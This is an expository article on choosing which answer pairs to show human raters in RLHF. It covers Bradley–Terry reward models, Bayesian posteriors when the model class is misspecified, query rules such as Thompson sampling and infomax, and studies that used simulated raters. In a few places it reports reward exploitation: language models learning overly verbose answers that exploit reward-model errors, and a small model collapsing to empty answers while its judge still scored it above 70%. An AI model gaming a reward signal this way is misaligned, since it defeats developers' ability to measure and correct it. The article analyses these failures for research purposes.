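# Uncertainty-guided preference collection when the reward model cannot represent what people prefer

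## Reward models, comparisons and uncertainty inside a fixed set of models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems, chiefly language models, on people's judgements of what the systems produce. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual pipeline in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers that people have written. They then show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and use the choices to fit a reward model, a function that gives each answer a score. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. Developers collect comparisons because most people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, especially when the aim is something like tone or harmlessness.

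Comparing pairs takes people's time, so it matters which pairs they see. One popular method is to ask about the pairs for which the reward model's predictions are most uncertain. The system computes this uncertainty over a fixed set of candidate reward functions that the developers chose beforehand. People's real preferences may match none of these candidates, but the system would still produce an uncertainty estimate, and the estimate would look no different.

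### From comparisons to scores

In a comparison, a person sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries. When asked who is president of South Africa, one language model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, and that one bit is all the information the reward model gets from the comparison. Nobody observes scores directly, so fitting them requires an assumption about how choices depend on scores.

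The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength p, a positive number, and sets the chance that A beats B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). In RLHF it is usual to write each strength as the exponential of a score r, which can be any number, and the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

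The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 people in 100 will choose A. With a difference of 3, the prediction rises to 95 in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give 73 in 100 again, because only the difference enters the formula, so comparisons can never reveal the absolute level of a score. The formula is convenient and often works, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) fairly calls it a "useful approximation" of human preferences.

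For each comparison, the training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the model gave A a probability of 0.73, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total penalty. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features of the answer, which come from inside a language model (a list of 4,096 numbers for Meta's LLaMA 7B). Finding the weights is then an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Larger systems usually take a whole pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train all of it on the comparisons.

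### The posterior, and two ways of being unsure

A fitted reward model is a single best guess. To express uncertainty, the learner needs a probability for every candidate model. The parameters θ pick out one member of the model class, which is the set of reward functions and choice rules that the learner can represent. The learner starts with a prior, which gives each θ a probability before any answers come in. After some answers, Bayes' rule gives the posterior, in which the probability of each θ is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability that θ assigned to those answers.

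Suppose, for example, that there are only two candidate reward models. The first scores answer A one point above answer B, the second scores B one point above A, and both start with probability one half. A person picks A. The first model gave that choice a probability of 0.73 and the second gave it 0.27, so the first now has a posterior probability of 0.73. If a second person also picks A, it rises to 0.88. Each choice of A multiplies the odds in favor of the first model by about 2.7, so after ten in a row the odds are roughly 22,000 to one.

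The uncertainty that shrinks here is epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which member of the class is right. More data can reduce it, but does not remove the noise in people's answers. Even a learner that was sure of the first candidate would still expect 27 people in 100 to choose B. The noise can be large. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) built a simulator of human raters from real preference data. When asked the same question twice, it gave the same answer only about 62% of the time, which is roughly the rate produced by a comparison on which people split 75 to 25. They attribute most of this inconsistency to differences between raters, since a single person seldom contradicts a recent answer.

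A query rule that didn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty would waste queries on pairs where people simply disagree. The rule should therefore choose pairs on which the candidate models disagree. Nobody can compute a neural network's posterior exactly, so Dwaracherla and colleagues approximate it with an ensemble of ten small networks that start from different initial weights and train on the same answers. The system treats a question as settled when the ten networks predict similar probabilities and as open when their predictions vary widely.

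### Thompson sampling and regret

William Thompson proposed the best-known rule for acting on a posterior in 1933, as a way to divide patients between two treatments in a clinical trial. The modern setting is the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler faces several slot-machine levers, or arms, each with a fixed but unknown probability of paying out, and has to learn which is best while playing. His rule, called Thompson sampling, draws one model at random from the posterior, picks the action that would be best if that model were true, observes the result, updates the posterior and repeats.

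Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, work through a case with three arms. The gambler has pulled the first arm 1,000 times and won 600 times, pulled the second 1,000 times and won 400 times, and pulled the third only five times, with two wins. A greedy gambler, who always plays the arm with the best estimate, stays with the first arm and most likely never finds out whether the third is better. One who sometimes experiments at random tries the second arm as often as the third, although the second has practically no chance of being best. Thompson sampling plays the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. These are also the posterior probabilities that each arm is the best one, so the exploration goes where it might change the decision. (The random draw is of a plausible success rate for each arm. It is a common mistake to think that the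 method draws a plausible win or loss.)

The usual measure is regret, the true value lost by not choosing the best available option, summed over rounds. If three arms pay out with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, each pull of the worst arm adds 0.2 to the regret, and a player stuck on it for a thousand rounds loses 200 wins on average. Greedy play gets stuck this way when, for example, the worst arm happens to pay out on its first two pulls. Its estimate then rises above the starting estimate of 0.5 for the others, and the player never returns to them. Russo and colleagues simulated this game ten thousand times. The average regret per round fell towards zero under Thompson sampling but levelled off above zero under greedy play.

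In the slot-machine case, the model class always contains the truth because it includes every possible success rate for every arm. Larger problems do not allow this, because the learner has to assume some structure that links the options, and that structure can be wrong. Another of the tutorial's examples is a commuter choosing among 184,756 routes, which are far too many to try one by one, so the learner might assume a travel time for each stretch of road. In a variant where delays on different roads were correlated, a version of Thompson sampling that treated them as independent did substantially worse than one that modelled the correlation. Language models are an extreme case, because nobody can collect comparisons on all possible answers and the reward model has to generalise from some answers to the rest. The feedback in that setting is also a choice between two answers rather than a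 payout, which is why the adaptation called double Thompson sampling draws two models and compares the answers that each ranks first.

### When no candidate is right

Statisticians call a model class misspecified when no member of it generates the data. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) defines the term for a learner that chooses actions. The class is misspecified if no single θ predicts the correct distribution of outcomes for every action, even if some θ are exactly right for some actions. In preference learning, comparisons take the place of actions in this definition.

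The misfit can lie in the reward function, when people care about something that the features do not capture, or in the choice rule. Liu and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism, and even a mild violation of this assumption puts the true preferences outside the model class. Suppose half the raters choose by the formula with scores of 4, 2 and 0 for answers A, B and C, and the other half click at random. Together they prefer A to B 69% of the time, and B to C 69% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that matched those two figures would predict that they prefer A to C 83% of the time, but they do so only 74% of the time. No set of scores reproduces all three figures, even though the raters who don't click at random all agree on the ranking.

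If every candidate is wrong, some are still less wrong than others, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures by how much. For one comparison, let f be the true share of people who choose A and m the share that a candidate predicts. The divergence is

D = f ln(f/m) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − m)).

D is zero when m equals f and positive otherwise. It measures how far the candidate's log-probability per answer falls short of a perfect predictor's, on average. With many different comparisons, the best-fitting parameter is the candidate with the smallest average D over the questions asked.

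Under Bayes' rule, each answer changes the log-odds between two candidates by the difference in the log-probabilities they gave it. Over many answers, the average change per answer approaches the difference between the candidates' divergences. Suppose 70% of people prefer A, and the class contains only two candidates, one predicting 60% and the other 40%. Their divergences are about 0.02 and 0.18. If the candidates start with even odds, then after 100 answers, 70 of them for A, the odds in favour of the 60% candidate are about 11 million to one, even though both candidates are false.

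Robert Berk proved the general result in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966). Under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a set of parameters that Berk named the asymptotic carrier. This set contains only the true value when the model is correct, and otherwise consists of the best-fitting parameters, of which there may be more than one. Berk also gave an example in which the posterior never settles within the set. The two-candidate case shows how this can happen. If people split 50 to 50, the predictions of 60% and 40% are equally bad, and the log-odds wander with the running difference between votes for A and votes for B. After 10,000 answers that difference is typically around 100, which is enough to make the posterior nearly certain of one candidate, though much later it may be nearly certain of the other.

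Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the theorem to classes of models that a finite number of parameters cannot describe. The posterior still concentrates near the models with the smallest divergence from the truth, at a speed that depends on the size of the class and on how much prior probability lies close to the best fit. A bigger class can bring the best fit nearer to the truth, but the posterior still converges to the best fit within the class.

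### What a narrow posterior is worth

A narrow posterior therefore reflects confidence about which models in the class fit best, not about whether the class itself is right. In the example with odds of 11 million to one, epistemic uncertainty is almost zero, but the posterior does not show that people choose A 70% of the time rather than 60%. Detecting that requires comparing the predictions with people's answers.

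The posterior's width is unreliable even as an error bar on the best fit. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews the theory for large samples. With a correct model, a 95% posterior interval also covers the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. With a misspecified model, the posterior is still bell-shaped and centred on the best-fitting parameter, but its spread no longer matches how much the estimate would vary from one dataset to the next. This mismatch is one motive for generalised posteriors, which alter the Bayesian update. Jewson adds that collecting more data generally does not remove the effect of a misspecified model, though it does reduce the effect of a bad prior.

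Berk's theorem assumes that the data come from a fixed source. This condition matters a great deal for preference collection, because a learner that picks its own questions does not have a fixed source. Dai and colleagues similarly distinguish statisticians, who mostly study wrong models on data from outside, from decision-makers, whose actions generate the data they learn from.

*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how the choice of questions changes what a wrong model learns. The truth is a curve, y = x² plus noise, and the learner fits a straight line through the origin, y = βx. If the data points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best slope is 0.75. If they are spread evenly over only the lower half of that range, the best slope is 0.375, and the line fits badly in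 the upper half. If the learner instead fits the right class, y = βx², the best value of β is 1 wherever the points lie, so the choice of questions affects only how fast it learns.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) derives a formula for perhaps the simplest case of this kind, in which two actions have different true chances of some outcome but the model has only one parameter for both. The best-fitting value is the average of the two true chances, weighted by how often the learner takes each action. If the true chances are 0.9 and 0.3, the best fit is 0.6 when the learner takes both actions equally often and 0.84 when it takes the first action nine times in ten. A best-fitting parameter is therefore defined only for a particular mix of questions.

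### A model that can only count length

In a small example of this setup, a prompt has three possible answers: short (length 1), medium (length 2) and long (length 3). People like the medium answer best and the other two equally. The reward model has a single parameter θ and scores an answer as θ times its length.

| Answer | Length | True utility | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 0 | θ |
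| Medium | 2 | 1 | 2θ |
| Long | 3 | 0 | 3θ |

No value of θ ranks the medium answer first, because 2θ exceeds θ only when θ is positive and exceeds 3θ only when θ is negative. A positive θ ranks the long answer first, a negative θ ranks the short answer first, and at θ = 0 all three tie.

If people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula applied to their true utilities, the choice rule is correct and the only error is in the reward function. They then prefer the medium answer 73% of the time when it is compared with either the short or the long one, and split evenly between short and long. The model gives "medium over short" and "long over medium" the same probability, σ(θ), because each pair differs by one unit of length. The true probabilities are 73% and 27%, so at least one of the two predictions is wrong for any θ.

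Real reward models have thousands of features, while this one has only one, and a designer who suspected the problem could fix it quickly. Length is still a realistic example; Liu and colleagues list overly verbose answers among the things that language models learn to produce when they exploit errors in a reward model. Jewson also notes that misspecification "cannot be ruled out even in some very complex models". Dwaracherla and colleagues base their simulated raters on a much larger language model than the one behind the learner's reward model, because real people may be more complicated than anything the learner can represent.

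In the three-answer example, a learner can hold a valid posterior over θ, update it by Bayes' rule after every answer, and use it to decide which of the three comparisons to show next. But every number used in that decision comes from a class of models in which the medium answer can never rank first. Does uncertainty computed in the wrong class lead the learner to show people the wrong comparisons?

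## Choosing which comparison to ask about

Uncertainty can lead a learner to ask about the wrong comparisons, depending on how the learner uses it to choose them. In the usual setup, a language model writes several candidate answers to a prompt, and a query rule picks two of them to show to a person. Sixteen candidates make 120 possible pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. One rule may rank a pair first that another rule would almost never show.

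### Five rules on one example

Suppose there are four candidate answers, and the posterior consists of two reward models that are equally likely to be right.

| Answer | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| D | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Both models score A and B far above C and D. They disagree about which of A and B is better, and disagree more strongly about which of C and D is better.

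Random querying ignores the scores, so each of the six pairs is equally likely to be chosen. It is standard practice in RLHF. Dwaracherla and colleagues call it passive exploration and implement it by sampling from the language model until they have two different answers.

Boltzmann selection uses the scores of a single reward model and does not use uncertainty. It gives each answer a weight of e^(r/τ), where r is the score and τ is the temperature, and draws two different answers with probabilities proportional to the weights. At a very high temperature, the weights are nearly equal, so the rule amounts to random querying. At a very low temperature, it almost always shows the two highest-scoring answers. With the average scores in the table and a temperature of 1, it compares A with B about 92% of the time.

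The weakness of Boltzmann selection is that averaging the models' scores hides their disagreement. Suppose the language model also wrote an answer E that scores 6 under model 1 and −2 under model 2. Its average is 2, so at a low temperature the rule would hardly ever show it. But if model 1 is right, E is the best answer.

The variance-maximising query, or infomax, selects directly for disagreement between the models. For each pair, it computes the variance across the models of the predicted probability that the first answer wins, then asks about the pair with the largest variance. For A against B, the two models predict 73% and 27%, so the variance is 0.05. For C against D, they predict 88% and 12%, so the variance is 0.15. On the other four pairs, both models confidently predict the same winner, and the variance is below 0.01. Infomax therefore asks the person to compare C and D.

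Expected information gain measures how much the person's choice should tell the learner about which model is right:

gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H is the entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable a choice is. The first term is the unpredictability the learner faces now, and the second is what would remain if it knew the right model. For C against D, the average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0.53 bits, so the gain is 0.47 bits. The gain for A against B is 0.16 bits. If both models had predicted 50% for C against D, the choice would be just as hard to predict, but the gain would be zero because the answer could not favour either model. The idea comes from the statistics of experimental design, and Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace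 Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, trace it to Lindley (1956) and MacKay (1992).

Infomax and expected information gain often choose the same pair, as they do here, but they can differ. When the disagreement is small, the gain is roughly proportional to the variance divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average prediction, so for a given variance it is higher when p is further from 50%. If two models predict 30% and 70% for one pair, and 63% and 99% for another, the first pair has the higher variance (0.040 against 0.032) but the second has the higher gain (0.19 bits against 0.12). Both rules rely on the assumption that one of the models produces people's answers. If none of them does, the gain can still be calculated, but it measures progress towards one wrong model rather than another.

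Double Thompson sampling draws a model at random from the posterior and takes the answer that model ranks first. It then draws a second model and does the same. If the two answers match, it redraws the second model, and after K failed tries it picks the second answer at random from the candidates. Dwaracherla and colleagues set K to 30. In the example, this rule compares A with B. If E is among the candidates, it compares E with B, because model 1 ranks E first and model 2 ranks B first.

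The random fallback matters once the models agree. Suppose the posterior is an ensemble of ten models and nine of them rank the same answer first. If the first draw selects that answer, all 30 tries at drawing a different one fail only about 4% of the time (0.9 to the power 30), so the tenth model's top answer is nearly always shown. If all ten rank the same answer first, every query on that prompt compares it with a random candidate. With a small ensemble, the rule therefore changes abruptly from comparing likely winners to comparing one answer with random others.

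### How an ensemble stands in for a posterior

Infomax, expected information gain and double Thompson sampling all need models drawn from a posterior, and an epistemic neural network provides a substitute for one. It takes an extra input, the epistemic index, alongside the prompt and the answer. Each value of the index gives a different reward model, so drawing an index at random replaces drawing a model from the posterior. An ensemble is the simplest case, in which the index is the member's number.

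Networks that train on the same answers can become very similar, which would make the system look more certain than it should. Dwaracherla and colleagues therefore penalise each member for moving away from its random starting weights. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, use a different design with 100 members. Each member adds the outputs of two small networks to a shared estimate of the reward. One has random weights that never change, and the other trains on people's answers. Training can cancel the random network's output where there are answers to learn from, but the members still differ elsewhere. The small networks together amount to less than 5% of the model's nine billion parameters.

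Disagreement among an ensemble's members might be uninformative, so Dwaracherla and colleagues tested it with pairs of related predictions. Single predictions are not enough for this test. Suppose half the members predict that 90% of people choose A and the other half predict 10%. Their average is 50%, the same as a single model that always predicts 50%. But if two people get the same question, the ensemble gives a 41% chance that both choose A, while the single model gives 25%. After 40,000 queries, the ensemble and a single reward model predicted individual choices about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at predicting several choices jointly, which showed that its disagreement carried information about what it had yet to learn.

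This check is limited under misspecification because all ten networks read the same fixed features, taken from the last layer of a language model. If those features leave out something people care about, every network leaves it out too, so the omission causes no disagreement for a query rule to find.

### The best answer, or every reward

In the four-answer example, infomax picks the comparison between C and D, two answers that no sensible system would give. The person's choice may still be useful, since a reward model generalises from one prompt to others, but it does little to settle whether to give A or B. Double Thompson sampling uses its queries to compare A and B, and learns little about C and D. It is designed to find the best answer, while infomax and expected information gain are designed to learn about all the rewards.

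Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* that the right aim depends partly on who sees the answers. When a company collects comparisons from the users of a live product, every poor answer makes the product worse for a user, so regret is the natural measure. When it pays raters, the answers they see can be bad as long as the final model is good. For paid raters, Liu, Chen and colleagues propose a hybrid that takes the first answer from a Thompson draw, then picks the candidate whose comparison with the first has the highest variance across the ensemble.

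They compared the hybrid with double Thompson sampling and with a pure uncertainty rule close to infomax. Double Thompson sampling showed the best answers during training, and the uncertainty rule showed the worst. The hybrid produced the best final model, followed by the uncertainty rule and then double Thompson sampling. Their explanation is that double Thompson sampling shows two answers of similarly high quality, so the language model learns less from each choice.

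Thompson sampling has some theoretical support when regret is the measure. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, prove that for one version of it the total regret after T rounds grows no faster than the square root of T, apart from factors that depend on the problem. The average regret per round therefore falls towards zero. The proof assumes realizability, which means that the learner's class of functions contains the true one, so the guarantee does not apply to a learner that cannot represent what people prefer.

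### Gains with simulated raters

Dwaracherla and colleagues gave the first strong evidence that the choice of rule matters for language models. Prompts came in batches of 32 from Anthropic's published dataset of requests for help. For each prompt, Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 candidate answers, the rule selected two, and a simulated rater picked one. The researchers then trained the reward model on the choices so far, up to the latest 3,200. Gemini Nano never changed. To measure progress, they used the reward model to pick the highest-scoring of 100 answers to each of 2,048 new prompts, and computed how often the simulated rater would prefer that answer to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

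Double Thompson sampling outperformed infomax, Boltzmann selection and random querying. It matched random querying's performance at 30,000 queries with about a tenth as many. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept refining the scores of answers it already had reason to reject. Boltzmann selection was the best of the rules that don't use uncertainty. On one prompt, where the simulated rater prefers a certain answer 57.5% of the time, the learner with Boltzmann selection still favored the wrong answer after 40,000 queries. The learner with double Thompson sampling also favored the wrong answer at times, but the right one always stayed within its margin of error, and the learner recovered.

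All the performance curves appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to the reward model's limited capacity. A misspecified model class should behave this way, because better questions get the learner to its best fit sooner, but that fit still does not fully capture what people prefer.

In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, reported a much larger experiment using a Gemma language model with nine billion parameters and about 200,000 training prompts. For each prompt, the current language model wrote 16 candidates, and the system chose the pair with the highest variance across the 100-member ensemble. This method is infomax, whereas double Thompson sampling had performed best in 2024. After every 64 choices, the system updated both the reward model and the language model.

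In one of their examples, the prompt asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. The rule selects the pair with the highest variance, which was "positive" against "Neutral". The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive" against "Positive sentiment", and a choice between those would teach the learner almost nothing.

With fewer than 20,000 choices, the system matched an offline system trained on 200,000. The offline system collected all its comparisons from the original language model before training anything else, so this tenfold reduction comes partly from the query rule and partly from updating the models as the answers arrive. It also comes partly from an "affirmative nudge", a small positive number added to every training signal, which stopped the collapse in performance that the researchers saw in earlier online methods.

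Asghari and colleagues also ran an online system that used the same nudge but picked two of the 16 candidates at random, which makes it the fair baseline for the query rule. The system with infomax did better. They attribute large gains to both online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration, but they don't give a separate multiple for the query rule.

Their best-known number, a 1,000-fold saving, is an extrapolation. They fitted curves of the form w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b) to the win rates, where n is the number of choices and a and b are constants, and extended them until a million choices under the new method matched a billion under offline training. The offline system actually received one 5,000th of that billion. The formula also lets the win rate rise towards 100%. In their setup the win rate is an average of Bradley–Terry probabilities, which stay below 100% unless the scores can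 grow without limit, and a reward model that cannot represent the rater's preferences might level off much sooner. Unlike the tenfold saving, which was measured, the 1,000-fold saving depends on there being no such ceiling.

### What the simulated raters leave out

Both studies used programs as raters. Dwaracherla and colleagues built their simulator from a large reward model based on Gemini Pro, which correctly predicts about 75% of human choices on comparisons it has not seen. Asghari and colleagues built a similar simulator with Gemini 1.5 Pro. In each study, the large reward model scores the two answers, and the program chooses between them at random with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula.

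These tests do include one kind of misspecification, because the learner's reward model is smaller than the rater's and probably cannot reproduce its scores exactly. The good results are therefore evidence that uncertainty-guided queries can work despite some misfit in the reward function. The misfit may be milder than it would be with human raters, though, since the learner and the rater come from closely related families of language models.

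The choice rule, on the other hand, is correct by construction, because the simulated rater chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula and the learner assumes the same formula. This also rules out cycles, which real majority preferences can form. If most choices favour A over B and most favour B over C, then A has a higher score than C and must win most of their comparisons too.

In these simulators, disagreement among people appears only as noise. Dwaracherla and colleagues describe theirs as a pool of raters, but every choice comes from the same set of scores, as if all the raters had the same tastes and the same tendency to waver. Lasting differences between groups of people can produce overall percentages that no set of scores reproduces, as in the case where half the raters click at random. Neither simulator can be used to test how well a query rule works under those conditions. The main experiments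 by Liu, Chen and colleagues have no noise at all, because their simulated rater always picks the answer with the higher score.

Both DeepMind studies also use the same simulator to label the comparisons and to score the result. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can hide a collapse in the model's answers. By step 500, a small Gemma model trained on choices made by a reward model called Beaver gave empty answers in all 16 samples, while its win rate as scored by Beaver was above 70%. Nothing suggests that the DeepMind models collapsed like this, but a high win rate from the simulator would not have ruled it out.

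### Random pairs as a rival

Oh and colleagues tested active selection in general using online direct preference optimisation (DPO), and found no consistent advantage over random pairs. DPO trains the language model directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, but it still implies a reward for each answer, based on how much more probable the answer has become than it was under the original model. The language models had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and the judges were three reward models and three versions of GPT-5.

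Random pairs often did better than actively selected ones. With GPT-5 as the judge, the 7-billion-parameter model beat its starting version 54.7% of the time after training on random pairs and 49.0% of the time after training on selected ones. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, the figures for the smallest model were 85% and 66%. Active selection also increased the time for each cycle of querying and updating from 9 seconds to 181.

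The main exception was a small Gemma model trained for harmlessness. With Beaver as the judge, its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by almost 10 points on average when it learned from random pairs, with huge differences between runs, but stayed level when it learned from selected pairs. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may prevent collapses in fragile models. But in their own results, a Llama model trained to follow instructions lost about 9 points on average with selected pairs and gained about 1 with random ones.

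These findings look like a contradiction of the DeepMind results, but the studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Query rule | Learner | Source of choices | Active against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Double Thompson sampling, 10-member ensemble | Reward model on Gemini Nano | Larger reward model, Bradley–Terry | About a tenth of the queries |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Thompson draw, then highest variance | Pythia models, 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, mostly DPO | Reward model; GPT-4o-mini in one test | A half to a fifth of the queries |
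| Asghari and colleagues | Highest variance, 100-member ensemble | 9-billion-parameter Gemma with a reward model | Larger reward model, Bradley–Terry | Better, no separate figure |
| Oh and colleagues | Policy entropy, then largest reward margin | Models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, DPO | Three reward models and GPT-5 family | No consistent gain |

The query rule is probably the most important difference. Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, which uses no ensemble or posterior. It selects the prompts where the language model's answers vary most, then the answer pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. A large difference means the model is confident about which answer is better. In the four-answer example, applying such a rule to the average scores would pair A or B with C or D, and the two models agree on those pairs. Such a query helps when the model is confidently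 wrong, but the rule does not look for pairs on which plausible models disagree.

Liu, Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence on this point because they tested a margin-based rule of the same family and their ensemble hybrid in one system. With a one-billion-parameter model, the margin rule led to much faster learning than random pairs did, but at 6.9 billion parameters it did no better than random pairs. The hybrid kept its lead at every size. The hybrid also trains the language model on extra choices supplied by the ensemble, but in a separate test on the smallest model, active selection helped without this addition.

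Model size and training method explain less. Asghari and colleagues found a benefit with a larger model than any that Oh and colleagues used, and the hybrid succeeded with DPO. The choice of judge is harder to rule out as an explanation. When GPT-4o-mini made the choices instead of the reward model, the margin rule improved quickly at first but finished behind random pairs, while the hybrid still came first. So an ensemble rule has passed at least one test in which the answers did not come from a Bradley–Terry formula, although GPT-4o-mini is a single judge rather than a group of people with different tastes.

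The results therefore do not conflict directly. Oh and colleagues give good reason to doubt the margin rule, but they leave open whether ensemble disagreement would have beaten random pairs with the same judges. The computing overhead they report is also specific to their method. Zhou and Biyik report that active selection added only about a fifth to the running time of theirs, and when people supply the labels, a few minutes of computing may be little compared with the raters' time.

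Zhou and Biyik studied much smaller reward models, for tasks such as simulated walking and steering through mazes, with 60 queries per run. They tested five ways of approximating the posterior, comparing expected information gain with random querying for each. They scored the reward models on how well they predicted new choices over the course of learning. Compared with random querying, expected information gain raised the score by 0.12 with an ensemble of five networks, 0.04 with a Gaussian approximation around the fitted weights, and 0.03 with a method that samples only the last layer's weights. With dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network, it scored slightly lower than random querying.

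Zhou and Biyik's own method tracks uncertainty in a small subspace of the network's weights, with 200 dimensions in most experiments. Active selection improved it by only 0.01, which is not statistically significant. Even with random questions, it beat the ensemble with actively chosen ones by about 0.04. So the ensemble's large gain from active selection came partly from its weak starting point, and improving the posterior helped more than improving the questions. When Zhou and Biyik chose questions by disagreement or by the entropy of the average prediction instead of expected information gain, the active versions of the two best methods no longer beat the random versions. The controllers they trained with the reward models all performed about equally well.

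Those results come from simulated choices that follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Zhou and Biyik also repeated the comparison with choices that real people had made on a crowdsourcing platform. None of the five methods predicted these choices well, and the advantage of active selection disappeared, with none of the active versions beating random querying. This was a small experiment on control tasks, so we can't conclude from it what would happen with a large language model. But it is the only one of these comparisons that used human answers, since the language-model studies in the table all used programs as raters. Zhou and Biyik think the likely cause is that the raters had different preferences, which the models could not represent, but they did not test this.

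## Finding out how the reward model fails to fit

People's preferences can fall outside the model class for reasons other than differences between raters, the cause that Zhou and Biyik suspected. The cause matters in practice because a larger network removes only some misfits. Here, a larger network means one that still reads the same prompts and answers, gives each answer a single score, and uses the Bradley–Terry formula. The examples in the table are invented.

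| Misfit | Example | Would a larger network cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing features or capacity | 73% prefer the medium answer to the short one, and 73% prefer it to the long one. A model that counts only length predicts 50% for both. | Yes, if the text contains what people care about |
| Wrong link between scores and choices | 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 90% prefer A to C. Scores that match both 60% figures predict 69% for A over C. | No |
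| Groups of raters pooled into one score | An extra paragraph costs 80% of raters 1 unit of utility and gives the other 20% a gain of 10. The average gain is 1.2, but 80% vote against it. | No, unless it also learns who the rater is |
| Cyclic preferences | Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best-fitting scores are all equal and predict 50%. | No |
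| Preferences that change during questioning | A rater picks A over B 80% of the time early in a session and 40% of the time later. The model predicts 60% throughout. | No, unless it also reads the session's history |
| Systematic mistakes by raters | A correct answer is worth 1 and a subtly wrong one 0, but 70% of raters pick the wrong one. The model scores it 0.85 higher. | No, it would copy the mistake |

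Missing features and missing capacity are the kinds of misfit that more computing can fix. In the three-answer example, a network that read the whole text could learn scores of 0, 1 and 0, which fit every percentage. Sometimes the model has all the features it needs but combines them wrongly. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) simulates people who decide by a small decision tree while the learner fits a weighted sum. A more flexible model could represent the tree.

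A wrong link often doesn't harm the ranking. In the table's example, A does better than B against C and also beats B directly, so scores fitted to equal numbers of each comparison still put A first. But the predicted percentages are wrong, and query rules such as expected information gain use those percentages to choose queries.

In the examples of pooled raters and mistaken raters, the scores fit the votes perfectly. These models are correctly specified in the strict sense, because a member of the model class matches how people vote. But the votes do not measure what the designer wants, and comparing the model's predictions with the votes would never reveal this.

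### Why a single score excludes cycles

A Bradley–Terry reward model cannot represent a cycle, and the simulated raters could not produce one, because in both cases the answer with the higher score always wins the majority. A bigger network can compute the scores in a more complicated way, but it still gives each answer one score, so the majorities it predicts always follow a ranking.

The formula also restricts the percentages when there is no cycle. The log-odds of a choice, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal the difference in scores, so the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. They add up to 2.08 in the table's cycle, where each is 0.69, and to −1.39 in the wrong-link example.

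A different link would remove the second problem but not the first. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, count a reward model as capturing people's preferences if it always gives the higher score to the answer that the majority prefers. They prove that, when no pair is tied, such a model exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Their condition doesn't depend on how scores are converted into percentages, so the result holds for every link.

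Cycles can come from raters who are each consistent. If a third of them rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A single person can also have cyclic preferences when different qualities decide different comparisons. Suppose a rater picks the more accurate answer unless the accuracies differ by less than three points, in which case the rater picks the shorter one. If A, B and C have accuracies of 90, 88 and 86 and lengths of 300, 200 and 100 words, the rater prefers B to A and C to B. But the accuracies of A and C differ by four points, so the rater prefers A to C.

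Three answers can be ranked in six ways, and Liu, Long and colleagues found by simulation that about 6% of the possible mixes of those rankings produce a cycle when pooled. They also prove that, with at least three raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. The proof assumes that raters draw their rankings at random, either uniformly or by repeatedly picking the next-best answer with probabilities proportional to fixed weights.

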